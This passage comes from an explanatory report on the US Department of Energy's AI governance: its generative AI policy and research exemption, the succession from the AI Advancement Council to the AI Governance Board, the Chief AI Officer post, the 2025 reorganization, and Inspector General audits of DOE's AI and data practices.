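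The letter also introduces two principles that are not among the nine in Executive Order 13960. Under a 2025 executive order on "woke AI", large language models that agencies buy must be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. DOE's contracting officers must write both requirements into new contracts, and a supplier that breaks them can lose the contract. As far as the public documents show, DOE never had a similar contract clause for the principles in Executive Order 13960.

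But the letter leaves out management and operating contracts, under which contractors run most of the national laboratories, so for now the department's strictest check does not apply to those contracts. DOE said that applying the policy to research was complicated and promised further guidance.

### The generative AI guide and policy

Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, came into wide use after the order, and DOE first responded by issuing advice. The Chief Information Officer's staff issued a reference guide in August 2023, according to MeriTalk's *DoE Prepping Version 2 of GenAI Responsible Use Guide*, and then revised it to reflect President Biden's executive order on AI. The 61-page second version came out in June 2024. beSpacific's *Energy releases generative AI guidance for employees, contractors*, quoting FedScoop, noted that it was not formal policy.

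The guide told staff not to put nonpublic data into a generative AI system unless they had the necessary rights or were using a tool approved for the purpose. It also suggested a privacy impact assessment before deployment and special training for employees with access to protected data, FedScoop reported.

The Department of Energy issued a binding policy on 29 December 2025, the last day of the 270-day period OMB had allowed in M-25-21. The policy, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025; DOE P 203.1), makes users responsible for the accuracy of any AI output they rely on. They must check the output as thoroughly as the risk warrants, and label AI output that has a legal or binding effect.

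Under the policy, nobody may deploy a high-impact generative AI use without the Chief AI Officer's approval, even if DOE has already approved the same tool for something else. The rule took effect on 2 April 2026, and staff had to bring older high-impact uses into compliance by then or stop them. As with the checklist, a system's owner is responsible for identifying it as high-impact.

The original policy exempted research unless its purpose was to develop generative AI applications "for the Department's or our Nation's use", such as the Genesis Mission, DOE's large program to apply AI to science. DOE removed that exception on 28 January 2026, within a month of issuing the policy, so all basic and applied research is now exempt. DOE does not appear to have replaced the policy, and the May 2026 purchasing letter still cites it.

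DOE labeled this an administrative change and did not explain it in the document. The effect could be substantial because DOE does so much research. A laboratory team developing a generative AI tool for DOE's own use would have come under the December text, but can now argue that its work is exempt research. M-25-21 still excludes applications meant for agency use from its research exemption, so OMB's minimum practices could apply to a project that DOE's own policy no longer covers.

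### Where the order still appears

The order still applied after OMB replaced the 2024 memo with M-25-21. The new memo instructs agencies to keep their AI "trustworthy, secure, and accountable, in accordance with Executive Order 13960" and to align their internal policies on IT, data, cybersecurity and privacy with the order. It also makes the government-wide council of Chief AI Officers responsible for advancing the order's principles. The memo cites Section 6 of the order for these principles, but they are in Section 3.

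Some of the principles are reflected in the minimum practices. For example, testing before deployment supports accuracy, and continued monitoring is itself one of the principles. No minimum practice is specifically about understandability, though OMB encourages agencies to prefer models that are easier to explain. The nine principles still apply on their own to AI that the order covers but that is not high-impact.

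## Who governed AI in the department, from 2022 to now

DOE first gave senior oversight of AI to a council of five officials in 2022. By 2024 the council was much larger, and in 2025 an AI Governance Board took over its role. AITO's work went mainly to the Chief Information Officer's staff and the Office of Science, while a new technology office took the lead on AI policy. The Chief AI Officer now has the most direct power over individual AI systems, but as of October 2026 it was unclear who held that post.

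### The council of 2022

David Turk, then Deputy Secretary of Energy, approved a charter for the AI Advancement Council in 2022. OpenGov Asia listed its five members:

- the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, who is also an under secretary, as one co-chair;
- the under secretary responsible for science and innovation, as the other;
- AITO's director, as executive secretary;
- the General Counsel;
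- the Director of the Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence.

The exact signing date is unclear, but DOE had at least planned the council by April 2022, when Isom described it in an interview with the IBM Center for The Business of Government.

The council was to coordinate AI across the department, set priorities and advise AITO on its strategy. AITO wrote the strategy and handled the council's administration. AITO's director sat on the council, prepared its business and received its advice. This probably gave a small office a good deal of influence over what two under secretaries discussed.

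Another AITO team had set up the Responsible and Trustworthy AI Task Force, which had members from across DOE and was to send proposals upwards. The design also put an AI Program Committee below the council. Neither the committee's membership nor any record of its work appears to be public.

It is less clear who could make binding decisions. OpenGov Asia mentions no power for the council to stop an AI project or move money between programs. Each co-chair could presumably give orders within their own part of the department even without the council. Under Executive Order 13960, the responsible AI official approved the consistency plan.

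The membership was better suited to DOE's missions than to carrying out the order. Two of the five members led nuclear security and intelligence, where the order excludes much of the AI. Neither the Chief Information Officer nor the officials responsible for privacy and civil rights had a seat, although the General Counsel could have raised legal concerns.

DOE does not seem to have published any of the council's minutes or decisions from this period, so it is unclear how often the council met.

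### AITO's work moves elsewhere

President Biden's AI order of October 2023, Executive Order 14110, required DOE to create an office to coordinate its work on critical and emerging technologies. DOE launched the Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies on 12 December 2023 (Dabbs, 2023, *DOE launches AI office*). Helena Fu became its director and DOE's Chief AI Officer.

The new office had a broader scope than AITO. *DOE Launches Critical and Emerging Technology Office* (Taylor, 2023) lists its planned tasks as coordinating laboratory research on AI, biotechnology, quantum computing and semiconductors, building partnerships with universities and companies, and informing policy. The list does not include checking DOE's own AI systems, though Fu took on part of that job as Chief AI Officer.

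DOE dissolved AITO at about the same time, but the exact date is not public. The office still existed on 15 November 2023, when Jonnie Bradley signed its reply to GAO. Just after the December launch, FedScoop reported that DOE had dissolved it. A spokesperson said that AITO's work "will be absorbed into other areas of the Department", so the transfer may have taken longer.

Most of AITO's work went to offices other than Fu's, mainly the Office of Science and the Office of the Chief Information Officer, according to the spokesperson. The Chief Information Officer's staff took over the inventory, and Bridget Carper, one of the deputies there, became the responsible AI official. DOE does not seem to have announced which office would maintain the AI Risk Management Playbook.

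One practical reason to move the inventory was that the Chief Information Officer's staff already dealt with every office about its IT. But in early 2024, an employee with doubts about an AI system could reasonably have gone first to any of three offices. Carper provided some continuity. In October 2026, MeriTalk quoted her, now under the name Bridget Carper Arnone, as a deputy chief information officer on AI adoption at DOE.

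AITO's name reappeared in 2025 on the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence & Technology Office* web page. By then the page was devoted to the Scientific Superintelligence project under Ritankar Das, a newly arrived chief technology officer. It described no role for his team in governing DOE's use of AI, which had been AITO's job. The page still contained template text, including a postal address for "The Office of Placeholder", so it is weak evidence that DOE had properly re-established the office.

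### From council to board

By 2024, the Deputy Secretary chaired the AI Advancement Council, whose membership list had 37 entries. In September 2025, the Department of Energy's *CIO Governance Board Membership List* (2025) still included the council, with the Chief AI Officer as vice-chair and the Chief Information Officer as a member.

One month later, the Department of Energy's (DOE) 2025 compliance plan described an AI Governance Board with the same chair and vice-chair and did not mention the council. DOE had probably renamed or reorganized the council. The September list gave the council's purpose as "to coordinate and govern AI issues", and DOE's December 2025 policy on generative AI described the board's job in almost the same words.

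| | Council, 2022 | Council, 2024–2025 | Board, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Two under secretaries | Deputy Secretary | Deputy Secretary |
| Vice-chair | None listed | Chief AI Officer | Chief AI Officer |
| Members | Five senior officials | 37 entries in 2024 | Federal staff from offices including IT, cybersecurity, data, budget, statistics, legal, privacy, civil rights and civil liberties |

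DOE did not say in the plan how many seats the board has.

The change of chair may matter more than the change in the council's size, because the Deputy Secretary outranks the two under secretaries and can settle a disagreement between them about a shared AI system. In 2022, nobody on the council outranked them.

Five senior officials can reach a decision quickly, but they may miss problems outside their own fields. For example, the 2022 council had a lawyer who could have objected if DOE had wanted to use AI to screen job applicants, but it had no civil rights or privacy official. A body with dozens of members is more likely to notice such a problem, but it is harder to convene, and each member has less reason to feel responsible for the result.

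### What the board does

The board develops DOE's rules for AI, contributes to its AI strategy, supports the yearly inventory and recommends a department-wide budget request for AI. It also resolves policy conflicts that lower groups cannot settle. Its duties include encouraging industry accreditation bodies that would develop nuclear quality standards for AI.

DOE expects the board to let trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level" assess and accept the risks of an AI use, rather than approve AI systems one by one. The Chief AI Officer decides on waivers and terminations.

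The board must meet at least once a year, or more often if the chair and vice-chair ask. Annual meetings are not unusual for a DOE body of this rank. The executive council on cybersecurity and IT, which the Deputy Secretary also chairs, meets annually, according to the September 2025 list. A lower-ranking board on information management, under the Chief Information Officer, meets "bi-monthly".

The board oversees the AI Working Group, which is made up of subject experts from DOE's program offices and probably does most of the coordination. In 2024, auditors described an AI working group at DOE that met every two weeks. A board on a yearly schedule would find it hard to deal with a faulty system or a new White House deadline, so it matters a lot which problems the working group refers to the board.

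The director of the Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies prepares issues for the board and writes up its decisions in a "Summary of Conclusions". DOE should therefore have a record of the board's decisions, although it does not appear to have published any of these summaries. No such record can be shown to exist for the 2022 council.

### The place of outsiders

All members of the board must be federal employees. The chair and vice-chair may invite outsiders to give information or individual advice, but the outsiders cannot take part in the board's decisions. DOE also tells the board not to invite the same outsiders regularly, so that nobody appears to be a permanent member or to get preferential treatment. Another reason may be the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which DOE does not cite in the plan but which generally requires open meetings when the government sets up an advisory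 group with outside members.

DOE counts the national laboratories as outsiders for this purpose because contractors run most of them. Laboratory staff, who build much of DOE's AI, can therefore brief the board but not vote on its rules. This keeps contractors from writing the rules for their own work, but it also excludes some of the department's best AI experts from most decisions. Laboratory directors had no seats on the 2022 council either.

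### The Chief AI Officer

Conner Prochaska took over the duties of Chief AI Officer in May 2025, according to ExecutiveGov. He has a law degree and had been a Navy intelligence officer. He had joined DOE that February as a senior adviser to the Secretary. He later became director of ARPA-E, DOE's agency for funding advanced energy technology, and still held that job in September 2026.

It is unclear whether Prochaska kept the AI post. GovCIO's *Who’s in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*, updated on 19 October 2026, lists DOE's Chief AI Officer as "Unknown" and Fu as the deputy. The federal CAIO Council's *Leadership & Members* page lists DOE without naming an official.

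DOE may have filled the post without publicizing the name. GovCIO could not identify the current officer at Homeland Security, Justice or Housing and Urban Development either. But waivers, purchases of high-impact AI and, under DOE's own policy, new high-impact uses of generative AI depend on this officer. If the post is vacant, it is unclear whether Fu can make these decisions as deputy.

The title may soon change too. In September 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, and some agencies now have chief SI officers. The Department of Energy's AI web page has a section headed "SI Governance and Implementation", but the section doesn't name the board or an officer. The department defines SI as systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, so the term covers ordinary AI and does not mean machines that surpass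 people.

### The reorganization of November 2025

Energy Secretary Chris Wright reorganized DOE on 20 November 2025 (Northey and Marshall, 2025, *Wright overhauls DOE, reflecting shift in US energy priorities*). The Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies became the Office of Strategy and Technology Roadmaps (Department of Energy, 2025, slides). DOE also created an Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum to lead its development of AI and advanced supercomputers, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025).

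Both offices report to Darío Gil, the Under Secretary for Science and a former IBM executive, as AIP noted. AITO also reported to the Under Secretary for Science when it started in 2019. Gil directs the Genesis Mission, DOE's largest AI program, so he now oversees both that program and the office that prepares the AI Governance Board's decisions. The board's chair does not report to him, which should help if the two roles conflict.

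DOE asked Congress for $3 million and eight staff for the renamed office in its *Office of Strategy and Technology Roadmaps FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. It had shown no separate funding for the office in the two previous years. The eight staff would coordinate AI, quantum science and other technologies across the department and its 17 laboratories. The director also serves as Deputy Chief AI Officer. The office can borrow staff from programs and laboratories, but it would be too small to inspect many AI systems itself.

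### Two Inspector General reports

DOE's Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, published two critical reports in December 2024, but neither was about Executive Order 13960. One was about how DOE manages risk and data in general, and the other tested DOE against a different law.

The first was the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy Should Invest in and Implement Enterprise-Wide Data Analytics* (2024). It criticized DOE for looking at department-wide risks "in a fragmented fashion". Each office and site identified its own risks, usually once a year in response to a data call, and DOE combined the results and ranked them by vote. DOE could therefore miss a risk that looked minor at every site but was serious for the department as a whole. The Inspector General wanted DOE to collect better data centrally and use it to set budgets. The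 report mentioned AI mainly as one of the tools that might help.

DOE replied that its program already combined the risks its offices identified, and that its leaders considered those risks when setting budgets. It said it would keep looking for ways to use data analytics. The Inspector General was not satisfied and answered that DOE had taken "some incremental steps" but had not adopted a department-wide data strategy.

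The report was not about AI governance, but the weakness it describes is relevant to DOE's AI inventory, which also relies on each office reporting on itself through a data call. DOE has since published a data strategy, but its October 2025 compliance plan still listed "fragmented data sources" and "inconsistent data quality" among the obstacles to using AI.

### One duty out of 13

The second report, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy's Integration* (2024), audited AI in DOE's intelligence work. It found that DOE had met only one of 13 requirements in the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2023. FedScoop's *Watchdog says DOE needs to improve data analytics* described this as "violating statutory responsibilities".

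That description is too harsh on DOE, because only two of the 13 duties were primarily DOE's. It had met one by appointing a Chief AI Officer for its Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence in February 2024, a separate post from the department-wide one. It had missed the other, a report to Congress on its AI efforts due in June 2023.

The remaining 11 duties belonged to the Director of National Intelligence, who heads the US intelligence agencies. DOE generally could not act on them until the Director issued policies or asked for its help. The audit's appendix also lists one of the 11 as fully implemented, because the Director had given agency heads new powers to fund prototype projects. By that count, two of the 13 duties were complete.

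The law was also meant to speed up AI adoption in intelligence work, and it included duties on buying software, recruiting staff and giving contractors access to secure rooms. Executive Order 13960 does not cover offices that do only intelligence work, so the score of one in 13 is almost no evidence of whether DOE followed the order.

The auditors found that the office was using AI from other agencies and planning several systems of its own, but had no AI policy and was not writing one. Its chief information officer had no experience deploying AI and intended to rely on ordinary IT controls. Officials also said the office had old equipment, too few staff with the right skills, and too little money in its 2025 budget to fully implement AI.

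DOE accepted all three of the auditors' recommendations. It promised to send the overdue report to Congress before 28 February 2025, develop requests for AI funding in the 2026 budget process, and offer regular AI training to all intelligence staff. The Inspector General considered these plans adequate. It is unclear whether DOE met the February deadline.

In December 2025, the Inspector General again addressed AI across the department in a yearly report on management challenges. According to MeriTalk, the office found that DOE still lacked a department-wide framework for governing AI and called for common standards that reflect how the laboratories develop and use it. DOE had described its AI Governance Board two months earlier. The board could eventually write such standards, but it has no laboratory contractors among its members.
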